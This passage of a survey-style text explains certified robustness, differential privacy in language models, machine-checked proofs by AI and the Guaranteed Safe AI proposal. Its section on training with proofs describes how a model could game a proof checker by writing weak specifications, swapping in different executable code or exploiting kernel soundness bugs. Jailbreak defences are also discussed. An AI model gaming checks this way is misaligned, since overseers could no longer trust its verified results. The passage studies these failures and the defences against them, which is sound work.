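where *L* is the loss, *y* the correct label and δ the attacker's change. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so developers use the worst δ that a short search finds. A ten-step search makes training roughly eleven times as expensive, but the finished network then needs only one pass per answer, compared with a hundred or more for smoothing. The search provides no certificate, although adversarial training has withstood stronger attacks better than most heuristic defences.

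Adversarial training and randomised smoothing also work well together. In 2019, Hadi Salman and colleagues adversarially trained the network inside a smoothed classifier and raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49 to 56 per cent. Although adversarial training is a heuristic, the certificate still came from the smoothing theorem.

### From pixels to ordinary language

A tiny change to the pixels never turns a cat into a dog, so an image classifier's answer should stay the same.

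In language, the size of a change is a poor guide to whether the answer should change. "Give the patient 5 mg" and "give the patient 50 mg" differ by one character, but a model that treated them alike would be dangerous. Conversely, two requests for the same harmful information may have no words in common. Developers of LLMs also worry about people who ask for dangerous help in ordinary sentences. Such a request is not a slightly altered version of a harmless one, so a guarantee that holds within a radius of an original input does not address the problem.

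Researchers have adapted smoothing to text by using random changes to words or characters as the noise. In 2020, Mao Ye, Chengyue Gong and Qiang Liu replaced random words with synonyms and took a vote among the resulting predictions, which certifies a classifier against word swaps from a fixed list. In 2023, Alexander Robey and colleagues applied random character changes to copies of a chatbot prompt and combined the results. This blocked many attacks that depended on precisely chosen character strings, but the guarantee required an assumption about how easily such changes disable those strings.

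Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved a simpler guarantee the same year. Their system deletes words from the end of a prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on each shortened version and refuses if the filter flags any of them. If the filter would catch a harmful request by itself, the system will also catch it with extra text, up to a set length, added to the end, because the original request is among the versions it checks. The theorem is sound and easy to understand, but it gives no protection when the filter misses the original request.

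AI companies mostly rely on heuristic defences, which have no mathematical guarantees but address the misuse that the companies worry about. They train models to refuse, pay testers to look for failures, retrain on what the testers find, run separate classifiers on prompts and answers, and watch accounts for signs of misuse. In early 2025, Anthropic reported that its "constitutional classifiers", trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Some participants in a public challenge still got past them.

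### Differential privacy

Randomised smoothing started as an application of differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 to protect people in databases. A procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets *d* and *d′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

$$P\big(M(d)\in S\big)\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,P\big(M(d')\in S\big)+\delta$$

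Here δ is a small allowance for failure, whereas in the previous formulas it was the attacker's change. A procedure that learns anything from its data must use randomness to satisfy the definition.

A survey can satisfy differential privacy by using coin tosses. Each person asked "Have you used illegal drugs?" tosses a coin in private. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A drug user says "yes" with probability 0.75 and anyone else with probability 0.25. The probability of either answer therefore differs by a factor of three between users and non-users, which makes ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. The researchers can still estimate the share of drug users, because each extra percentage point of users adds half a point to the share of "yes" answers.

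An ε of 2 allows a factor of *e*², or about 7.4. Suppose an insurer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that Anna's record was in the training data of a model for cancer patients. If we ignore δ, then by Bayes' rule nothing the insurer learns from the model can raise this above 7 per cent. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000 and the limit is 99.6 per cent. These are worst cases, and a real attacker usually learns much less. Differential privacy also doesn't stop anyone from drawing conclusions about Anna from general facts. If a model shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer who knows that Anna smokes can use this against her whether or not her record was in the data.

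Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, noticed that the same definition could protect a classifier. They treated a picture as the database and its pixels as the records. If a classifier's noisy scores are differentially private with respect to a small change in the pixels, the change can reduce the top label's average score by a factor of at most *e*^ε and raise any other label's by at most the same factor. With δ = 0, the answer therefore can't change if

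$$\mathbb{E}[\text{top score}]\ >\ e^{2\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{next score}]$$

With ε = 0.5, the top average score must be more than 2.7 times the next highest, so scores of 0.7 and 0.2 would pass but 0.6 and 0.3 would not. On ImageNet, this method certified 16 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5. Cohen and colleagues reached 49 per cent the following year, partly because they replaced the privacy argument with a proof designed for Gaussian noise.

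### Training with clipped, noisy gradients

To make a neural network private, developers limit what each record can contribute while the network is learning. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, set out the standard method, DP-SGD. Training normally works from a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which each parameter should change to reduce the loss. At each step of DP-SGD, the developer

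1. picks a random batch of *B* examples and computes a separate gradient *g* for each;
2. shrinks any gradient longer than a limit *C* to length *C*, which is called clipping;
3. adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to every parameter's total, and divides by *B*;
4. updates the parameters with the result.

In symbols, the noisy gradient is

$$\tilde g=\frac1B\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|/C)}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\right)$$

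Without clipping, one unusual medical record could produce a gradient too large for any reasonable amount of noise to hide. The privacy guarantee holds even against an attacker who has the trained parameters, knows the training procedure and controls all the other records.

Each training step uses up some privacy, so the losses have to be added up. Abadi and colleagues found a way to bound the total much more tightly. In one of their examples, each batch contains 1 per cent of the data, σ is 4 and training takes 10,000 steps. The best earlier theorem gave ε = 9.34, which allows a factor of about 11,000. For the same training run, their method gave ε = 1.26, which allows a factor of about 3.5.

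The networks in that work had at most a few million parameters, and storing a separate gradient for each training example takes a lot of memory in larger ones. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, Ullah, Aketi and Gupta (2026) use less memory by estimating each gradient's length from random samples. They prove that the privacy guarantee still holds with about as much noise as before, and they tested the method on a model with a billion parameters.

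Another problem is that training adds noise to every parameter's gradient. A clipped gradient has length at most *C* however large the network is, but the length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a network 100 times larger has noise ten times as long. Developers can compensate with bigger batches, because dividing by the batch size *B* reduces the noise, but this requires more data and computation per step.

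### Scaling laws and VaultGemma

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how these factors trade off. They trained language models of 4.5 to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise, and used the results to predict the best way to use a given amount of computation. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 10⁸ parameters, compared with about 10¹⁰ for ordinary training.

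Private training also gains little from extra computation beyond a certain point. With text from 100 million people and ε = 1, that point is about 10²⁰ operations, with a model of 114 million parameters. The largest known training run used about five million times as much computation. Sutton's "bitter lesson" counts against methods that can't use more computation, and private training is one of them unless the data or the privacy budget also grows. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally would take data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

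Google then trained VaultGemma, a differentially private language model with a billion parameters, ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and released it in September 2025. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens in each batch. That is about 53,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20 for compute-optimal training without privacy.

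| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion, not private | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion, not private | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of its privately pretrained open model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) estimate that private training leaves models roughly five years behind. No larger open model with private pretraining seems to have appeared since, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still uses VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained open model.

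VaultGemma's guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person or document. Long documents span several sequences, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. If a patient's story appears in three sequences, ε for the whole story is 6, which allows it to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 400. With seven sequences, the limit is over a million. Sinha and McKenna say that protection for each user would be better where developers know which data belong to whom, but developers can rarely tell this for text from the web.

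Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it 50 tokens from a training document and checking whether it produced the next 50. Google found no cases in about a million attempts, whereas every ordinary Gemma model had some. Other researchers later found that VaultGemma reproduced 7.6 per cent of 15,000 sequences exactly. The findings may be compatible, because differential privacy gives much weaker protection to text that recurs in many sequences.

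### The price of privacy

Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved that the amount of noise can't be very small. Suppose training goes through shuffled data once, in *M* steps. If

$$\sigma<\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\ln M}}$$

then an attacker who sees every update can do much better than guessing whether a given record was in the data. With 10,000 steps, the threshold is 0.23, and below it an attacker can be right at least 73 per cent of the time. A million steps lower it only to 0.19. In their experiments, noise at the threshold already reduced accuracy considerably.

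The theorem is compatible with a private model that performs well. Its bound applies to the noise before division by the batch size, so a developer with enough data can still dilute the noise by using larger batches. VaultGemma's σ was 0.61, well above the threshold, but its huge batches offset much of the noise. Ertan and van Dijk also trace the limit to the definition of the attacker. Few attackers see every update during training, and most users of a commercial model never see its parameters. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) similarly objects that DP-SGD protects a model's weights although a deployed model reveals only its outputs. That objection doesn't apply to models like VaultGemma, whose weights anyone can download.

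They also point out that most developers shuffle their data and go through it in order, but report an ε that assumes an independent random draw for every batch. Shuffling can give weaker privacy than independent draws, so the reported ε may be too low. VaultGemma's developers used random draws.

Differentially private models also make more things up. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia articles newer than its original training data, had it write articles on the same topics, and checked the claims. On recent AI topics, 37.7 per cent of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent with ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent with ε = 8. Without fine-tuning, the figure was 32.9 per cent. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but human checkers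 also found fewer claims supported by the source article when training was private.

VaultGemma did worse than every non-private Gemma model in the comparison. On science topics, 39.5 per cent of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored almost as high as VaultGemma, at 39.1 per cent, even though GPT-2 was older than all the articles and VaultGemma had probably trained on them.

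Some of this is the guarantee working as intended. If a fact appears in only one sequence, a private model should behave almost as if that sequence had not been in its training data, and this applies equally to a rare disease and a patient's address. But the model then gives a wrong answer instead of "I don't know". Ramesh and colleagues found that noise spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones. When they trained GPT-2 on invented facts, one appearance per pass through the data was enough with ordinary training, but 60 appearances weren't enough with ε of 13 or less. The experiment was small, so these thresholds probably don't apply to VaultGemma's much larger batches, but it suggests that a hospital with a few thousand records would have difficulty teaching a private model rare facts.

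### Cheaper protection, and who still wants the guarantee

Most developers protect privacy with heuristics. They remove personal details and duplicate passages from the training data, and block answers that copy it. In 2021, Katherine Lee and colleagues found that removing duplicates made language models produce memorised text about ten times less often. It also reduces the cost of training. Memorisation in Google's ordinary Gemma models has also fallen as the company changed their design and training.

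Output filters give weaker protection. A filter that looks for exact copies will miss a paraphrase that reveals the same private information, such as a patient's diagnosis. Removing duplicates from the training data doesn't protect someone whose details appear only once if the model memorises them. But it would make differential privacy more useful, since VaultGemma's guarantee is weakest for repeated text.

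Institutions that hold sensitive records have reasons to want more than this. A test covers only the attacks someone has tried, and a hospital can't take back a record once it has leaked. An attacker may also combine a model's answers with other data, including data that doesn't exist yet. Differential privacy covers these cases, and the privacy losses add up predictably when an institution releases several statistics or models from the same records. The US Census Bureau has adopted it, and Microsoft uses it for the usage data it collects from its software.

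Differential privacy's specification is also much closer to what people want than randomised smoothing's, which covers a radius around a picture. A patient might ask that the result be almost the same without their record, and someone else can check whether that holds. Google Research's *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a system that learns from data on people's devices and provides privacy guarantees that outsiders can verify.

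For language models, the most practical use is fine-tuning. A company can take an ordinary pretrained model and apply DP-SGD only when training it on its own records. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) does this with a code-completion model, and *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) presents a similar process for businesses with confidential data. The VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model "private" can be misleading, because it may already have memorised personal details during pretraining. That earlier memorisation matters less to a hospital whose legal duty is to its own patients. The hospital's main difficulty is that it has too few records to dilute the noise with huge batches, as Google can with web pages.

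## Machine-checked proofs of software and mathematics

Proving anything about a neural network is hard, partly because nobody chose its parameters one by one for a reason. Ordinary software is easier because it consists of small steps with defined effects, which one can use to prove a conclusion about every possible input. For decades such proofs took so much skilled labour that hardly anyone wrote them, but language models now write them for a dollar or two each.

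### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software in which someone writes a precise statement and a proof of it, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks every step. Many mathematicians use Lean, which dates from 2013. Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are older, and people have used them for longer to verify software.

In Lean, a proof is code. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and a proof about all whole numbers is a function that takes a number and returns a proof for that number. Lean's kernel checks that the pieces fit together, as a compiler checks that a program never multiplies a name by a date. The kernel allows a few rules of logic, and most work in Lean adds only three standard axioms.

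The kernel checks the finished proof, so it doesn't matter whether a professor or an LLM wrote it, or how many attempts failed first. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, says that mathematicians most like being able to work with people they have never met. Nobody has to trust a stranger's part of the proof, though someone still has to read the theorem statement to check that it is the intended one.

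### A short function and its proof

This function reverses the digits of a whole number, where `cur % 10` is the last digit of `cur` and `cur // 10` is what remains without it:

```
def reverse(x):
    cur, res = x, 0
    while cur != 0:
        res = 10*res + cur % 10
        cur = cur // 10
    return res
```

If *x* is 123, the pair (`cur`, `res`) goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and finally (0, 321). The specification defines the right answer mathematically:

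$$H(0,a)=a,\qquad H(c,a)=H\big(\lfloor c/10\rfloor,\ 10a+(c \bmod 10)\big)\ \text{ for } c>0$$

The goal is to prove that `reverse(x)` equals *H(x, 0)* for every *x*. The proof relies on an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass through the loop. Here the invariant is that *H*(`cur`, `res`) equals *H(x, 0)*.

1. At the start, `cur` is *x* and `res` is 0, so the two sides are identical.
2. Each pass replaces `cur` and `res` with exactly the pair on the right of the definition, so the value of *H* doesn't change.
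3. Each pass removes a digit from `cur`, so the loop must end. At that point `cur` is 0, and *H*(0, `res`) is just `res`, the number the function returns.

The example simplifies one from *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The original also handles negative numbers and returns 0 when the result doesn't fit in 32 bits. Claude Opus 5.5 found an invariant of this kind by itself and wrote about 150 lines of Lean in two minutes.

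The specification in this case is very similar to the program, so the proof may not seem to add much. Sorting shows the benefit of a proof more clearly. The specification "the output is in order and contains the same items as the input" applies to any sorting program, even one with a thousand lines of optimised code.

### What proofs used to cost

The best-known piece of verified software is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs apart). Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia announced in 2009 that they had proved its C code correct in Isabelle. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), the proof shows that the code matches a formal specification and is free of crashes and undefined behaviour. The code had about 8,700 lines and the proof about 200,000, or 23 lines of proof per line of code.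 The proof took around 20 person-years, including building the tools for it, whereas designing and writing the kernel took a little over two.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested what this could achieve in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. Researchers rebuilt critical parts of the software on a small quadcopter and an unmanned helicopter, using seL4 and other verified components. In 2015 professional hackers spent six weeks attacking the helicopter. They started with control of a non-essential part of its computer system but failed to reach the flight controls. The researchers had proved that the critical parts were isolated from the rest, which took much less work than verifying everything on board would have.

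Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted in 1979 that proofs of programs would never play the role that proofs play in mathematics. They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use it in their own work, finding mistakes along the way. They thought nobody would do this for a proof about a payroll program, because the proof would be enormously long and dull. They also pointed out that a real program's specification is itself long and complicated, and that programs keep changing, so the proof would need constant repair.

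A proof-checking kernel is a good answer to the objection about readers, because it checks tedious proofs as reliably as interesting ones. The objection that proofs take too much work to repair was fair as long as people wrote them. The objection about specifications has held up best.

### Language models write the proofs

In 2025 the start-up Math Inc. used an AI system to finish a Lean proof of the strong prime number theorem, which describes how common prime numbers are. It took three weeks and about 25,000 lines. A year later, Anthropic's Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, this took 11 days, 13 million lines of Lean and about six billion tokens of output. Claude therefore wrote about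 a thousand times as many lines per day as Math Inc.'s system, though lines are a crude measure.

The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a community effort on the same theorem and held a five-year grant for the work. Humans contributed to Claude's version only by occasionally telling it which part to do next.

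The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which, so dozens of them could each pick something useful to prove. The finished proof used 29,500 intermediate theorems.

In October 2026 the company Axiom Math did the same for the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how dozens of agents, under human direction, produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. The agents found many small errors in the published articles and 34 problems that were more noteworthy, and had to resolve them all to finish the proof. Decades of expert reading had left these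 gaps in place, which is some evidence against the view that social processes are what make proofs reliable.

Those projects translated known mathematics. OpenAI's release of 722 papers that month contained new results, and about 45 per cent of the papers came with Lean code. Buzzard warns in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog, that Lean hasn't always checked the main result of a paper that comes with Lean code. He counts 290 theorems with Lean code and says that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary, and OpenAI never claimed that it covered more.

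People still have to understand what the kernel has accepted, and that is getting harder. The statement of Axiom's theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions for the 26 exceptional groups. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded. This is reasonable for a classification, because a wrong list would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. A successful proof about software doesn't give the same reassurance about its specification, because a mistake in a specification often makes it easier to satisfy.

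In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome the technology but think that formalising everything as fast as possible, as some have called for, would probably do lasting damage.

### Verified software in 2026

Proving things about programs has become easier just as quickly, at least for small programs. *VeriContest* (2026) is a benchmark of about a thousand programming-contest problems in the language Rust. When it came out in May, the strongest model wrote correct code for 98 per cent of the problems but an adequate specification for only 57 per cent. Given both the code and the specification, it produced a valid proof for 14 per cent.

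By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had proofs for all 1,007 problems. Opus 5.5 wrote them in 35 hours for $1,792, at a median cost of $1.20 per proof. This result isn't directly comparable to the original score, which was for a single attempt. The researchers used their own tool, which translates Rust into Lean, and each agent could submit up to 40 attempts and test its ideas in between. But when they gave Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs under the benchmark's own rules, it proved 49, so the tool can't be the main reason for its success.

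The ability is recent. In a sample of ten theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model, failed all 43 of its attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten theorems at every effort setting except the lowest, for about 50 cents each.

Older proof assistants have benefited too. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) finds that an ordinary coding agent, given whole lemmas to prove in Rocq, does better than systems built specially for the job. *RAIN* (2026) reports a success rate above 90 per cent on Rocq code published after the model's release, so the model can't have memorised it.

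Whole systems are even harder to verify. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 Lean projects built from real software, with 2,705 specifications in total. The agents had to write both the code and the proofs. The best agent completed 27 projects, and ten were not completed by any agent. The hardest specifications concerned several modules at once, such as a requirement that a protocol stay consistent across all of them. Agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of first building a library of shared lemmas.

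On Fermat's Last Theorem, agents built such a library once they had an outline to work from. The failures in Vero may therefore be due as much to how the agents organised the work as to their ability to prove things. The agents in Vero also used models from mid-2026.

Machine-checked proofs are used in practice mostly where a bug is expensive and the specification is clear. Firefox has used verified cryptographic code since 2017. Amazon proves properties of a Lean model of Cedar, its language for access permissions, then tests the production code against that model. Serbanuta and colleagues at the company Asymptotic have used their verifier on code for the Solana blockchain since June 2026.

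### Specifications that prove too little

One of the specifications in Vero is for a bank. If an account doesn't exist yet and someone creates it, its balance must be zero:

$$\text{exists}(id, L)=\text{false}\ \Rightarrow\ \text{balance}\big(id,\ \text{create}(id, L)\big)=0$$

where *L* is the ledger. This looks fine. But suppose a programmer writes `exists` so that it always answers "true". The condition on the left never holds, so the specification is satisfied whatever `create` and `balance` do. Ye and colleagues guard against this by placing several overlapping specifications on every function, so that a cheat which satisfies one will usually break another.

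Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an existing method that writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The verifier accepted 99.1 per cent of the programs for one standard set of problems. Of those, 94.7 per cent made no claim about what the program should return, so the verifier had checked little more than that they would finish and wouldn't crash. Only 1.9 per cent of the accepted programs had a claim that referred to anything defined in a specification.

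That last figure slightly overstates the problem, because a program can state a good requirement without referring to a separate specification. The method's example prompt also did not ask for such claims, so the main fault is reporting "99.1 per cent verified" as if it meant "99.1 per cent correct".

Their own system requires every program to refer to a specification, but 11 to 15 per cent of its verified programs still failed hidden tests. A specification can be present but far too weak. For a function that should return the largest number in a list, the specification "the result is at least zero" allows it to return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7.

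Mathematicians make similar slips. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mistake that makes a statement weaker than intended is more dangerous, because Lean would accept a proof of the weaker statement.

### Errors around the proof and in the checker

The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988 that no proof about a program's text can guarantee what a physical machine will do. This is true of seL4, whose proof assumes that the hardware works as described.

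In early 2026 a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the code correct, as de Moura (2026) described in the talk *Lean*. That April, commenters on Hacker News (2026) discussed a memory error in Lean's runtime, the unverified C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The error did not affect the kernel, which checks proofs, so no proof was in doubt, but an error like this can still crash a program that has been proved correct.

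Translation adds another gap, because the VeriContest proofs are about Lean versions of Rust programs. Serbanuta and colleagues ran some of the translated programs on 19,555 test cases and got the same output as the originals every time. This is strong evidence that those programs were translated correctly, but it is not a proof. They also validated 658 of the translated specifications with tests and had an AI agent review the others, though in some groups it reviewed only a sample.

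The kernel itself can be wrong. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about halving even numbers and tripling odd ones. Lean's kernel and Nanoda, an independent checker, both accepted it, according to the security site Openwall (2026). The proof exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain data types. Such a bug lets someone prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. According to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan tracked down the bug three days later, and the developers had a fix an hour after the report.

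Independent checkers are supposed to catch proofs that exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake. According to the release notes for Lean (2026), the independent checker Nanoda didn't have the kernel's bug, but it had a different one, and a single proof could exploit both. Writing such a proof takes deliberate effort, so the kernel's bug gives little reason to doubt the proofs that people had already written in good faith. De Moura expects more cases, because "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels".

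### Training on proofs

A kernel is also useful as a grader in reinforcement learning. It rejects any proof with a gap, even one plausible enough that a reward model might accept it, and it can check millions of attempts without a human judge. Its error messages also show which goals are still open, so the model can work on those after a failed attempt.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way, by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean. Together with a geometry program, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

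Machine checking works only if the model can't change the statement it has to prove. If it can write its own specification, training will reward it for writing easy ones. Serbanuta and colleagues therefore accept a proof only if the statement is identical, byte for byte, to the one the agent received. Ye and colleagues copy the agent's work into a fresh version of the project and reject any new axioms. Lean lets a programmer attach separate, faster code to a function, so an agent could prove a theorem about one version and have the computer run the other. Ye and colleagues screen for this too. A model could also exploit a bug in the kernel, and a model that is better at proving theorems is more likely to find one.

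### The program and its author

All these proofs cover only what an AI model has produced. The proof that `reverse` returns the right digits would be equally valid if the model that wrote it had harmful goals. Much of the appeal is that a bank could use code from a model it doesn't trust, if it trusts the specification, the checker and the machine. This is also why the UK's research agency ARIA is funding tools that make specifications and proofs easier to write.

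But the bank can't use the proof to predict what the same model will do on its next task. Most tasks people give a chatbot or an agent, such as giving medical advice or deciding which emails to delete, have no theorem to check. Proving something about the model itself would mean verifying the network, which nobody can yet do for a language model.

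## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general approach to AI safety based on checking what a model produces before it affects the world, because nobody can yet prove much about a large language model itself. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark were among the co-authors. The group argued that testing alone could never justify enough confidence in a powerful system. They noted that OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got past its safeguards within a day of release. They wanted AI to follow the example of bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later cut the rate to under 0.4 per cent.

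A guaranteed safe system, as the proposal defines it, has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes, or bounds the probability that it fails to. The world model is needed to prove claims about effects as well as outputs. For example, verifying a neural network by itself can show that it never outputs "open the floodgate", but proving that nobody downstream drowns also requires a model of the river.

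Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Verdicts of human judges | Improvised tests |
| 2 | AI that generates causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
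| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for a few simple properties | Randomised tests |
| 4 | Models proved consistent with the laws of physics | Logic, with neural networks standing for human concepts | Automated search for failures from outside |
| 5 | None needed, because the proof covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, using the system's internal states |
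| 6 | | Hand-written, for comprehensive properties | Search that would cover every case if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, starting with likely failures |
| 8 | | | The same, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Proved upper bound on the probability of failure |
| 10 | | | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

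A strong guarantee requires a verifier at level 8 or above. The levels measure ambition more than feasibility, and nobody knows how to write a level 7 specification. A system can also mix levels, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a much rougher one of its users.

### A controller for a power grid

Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency falls when demand exceeds supply. In a much simplified version, a small neural network adjusts the supply once a minute. Let *x* be the deviation from 50 hertz, *u(x)* the effect of the network's action, and *w* the effect of unpredictable changes in demand and wind. The world model is

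$$x_{t+1}=x_t+u(x_t)+w_t,\qquad |w_t|\le 0.1$$

and the specification is that *x* always stays between −0.5 and 0.5. The verifier has to prove one fact about the network:

$$|x+u(x)|\le 0.4\quad\text{for every } x \text{ between } -0.5 \text{ and } 0.5$$

If this holds and the deviation is within the limits now, the worst disturbance can move it to 0.5 at most, so it will still be within the limits a minute later. The same reasoning applies to every minute after that, like the loop invariant in the proof about reversing digits. Existing tools can easily verify the network because it has only one input.

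The proof assumes that the equation describes the grid, that the sensors are accurate and that no disturbance exceeds 0.1 hertz. In August 2019, Britain lost two large generators almost simultaneously after a lightning strike. The frequency fell to 48.8 hertz and about a million customers lost power. A model that allowed for the loss of only the largest single generator would have excluded this event, so a controller proved safe under that model could still have failed.

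Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such errors by giving the world model itself a probability of being wrong. If that is at most ε at each step, the guarantee holds over *n* steps with probability at least

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε at one in a million, this is 99.9 per cent for a day of one-minute steps but 59 per cent for a year. To keep the yearly risk below one in 10,000, ε would have to be about one in five billion. Nobody could confirm that figure from records of disturbances, because the grid hasn't been running long enough.

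The frequency limit is also a stand-in for what people care about, which is whether anyone gets hurt. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan for a UK research programme, gives a more direct specification:

$$P_\omega\big(\exists v:\ H_v(\text{AI},\omega)\ \wedge\ \neg H_v(\text{nothing},\omega)\big)<10^{-4}$$

Here *H_v* means that person *v* comes to harm, and ω stands for all the chance events the AI doesn't control. The formula limits the probability that someone comes to harm who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing. The baseline matters a great deal because a grid with no controller would soon fail, so the specification would allow almost any blackout on the grounds that it "would have happened anyway". A sensible engineer would compare the AI with the existing controller instead.

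Dalrymple also describes a way to use an AI model that is too large to verify. Suppose a large model looks for the cheapest mix of power stations, and a simple backup controller cancels any deviation it measures. With the deviation at 0.3, the large model proposes an action that would add 0.15. A checker calculates that the worst disturbance would then take the deviation to 0.55, so it rejects the action and the backup takes over. The backup also takes over if the checker runs out of time. The large model doesn't have to be verified because the backup can recover from every state the checker allows.

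A real grid has thousands of variables, so a direct proof may be impractical. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's second thesis, proposes neural certificates for such cases. One kind uses a function *B* that is at most zero in every starting state and above zero in every unsafe one. If *B* can never go from zero or below to above zero in a single step, the system never reaches an unsafe state. In the small example, *B(x)* = |*x*| − 0.5 works. For a real grid, engineers could train a second network to be *B*, then prove that it meets the three conditions. Checking a certificate takes much less work than finding one, but it still requires verifying neural networks, which can take exponentially long.

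### Can the world model be good enough?

Andrew Dickson published a detailed case against the proposal in 2024. He argued that proofs are about symbols, and that somebody still has to show that the symbols match the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that the code would run correctly, not that the rover would land safely. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software, so perfect code would still leave about four fifths of the risk.

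He thinks the gap is much wider for the threats that most concern AI safety researchers. To predict whether a new virus is dangerous, he says, researchers would have to simulate it in a human body for years, but a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Some of the proposal's own examples are open to this objection. For an AI that diagnoses diseases, Dalrymple and colleagues include "a model of the human body" in the world model.

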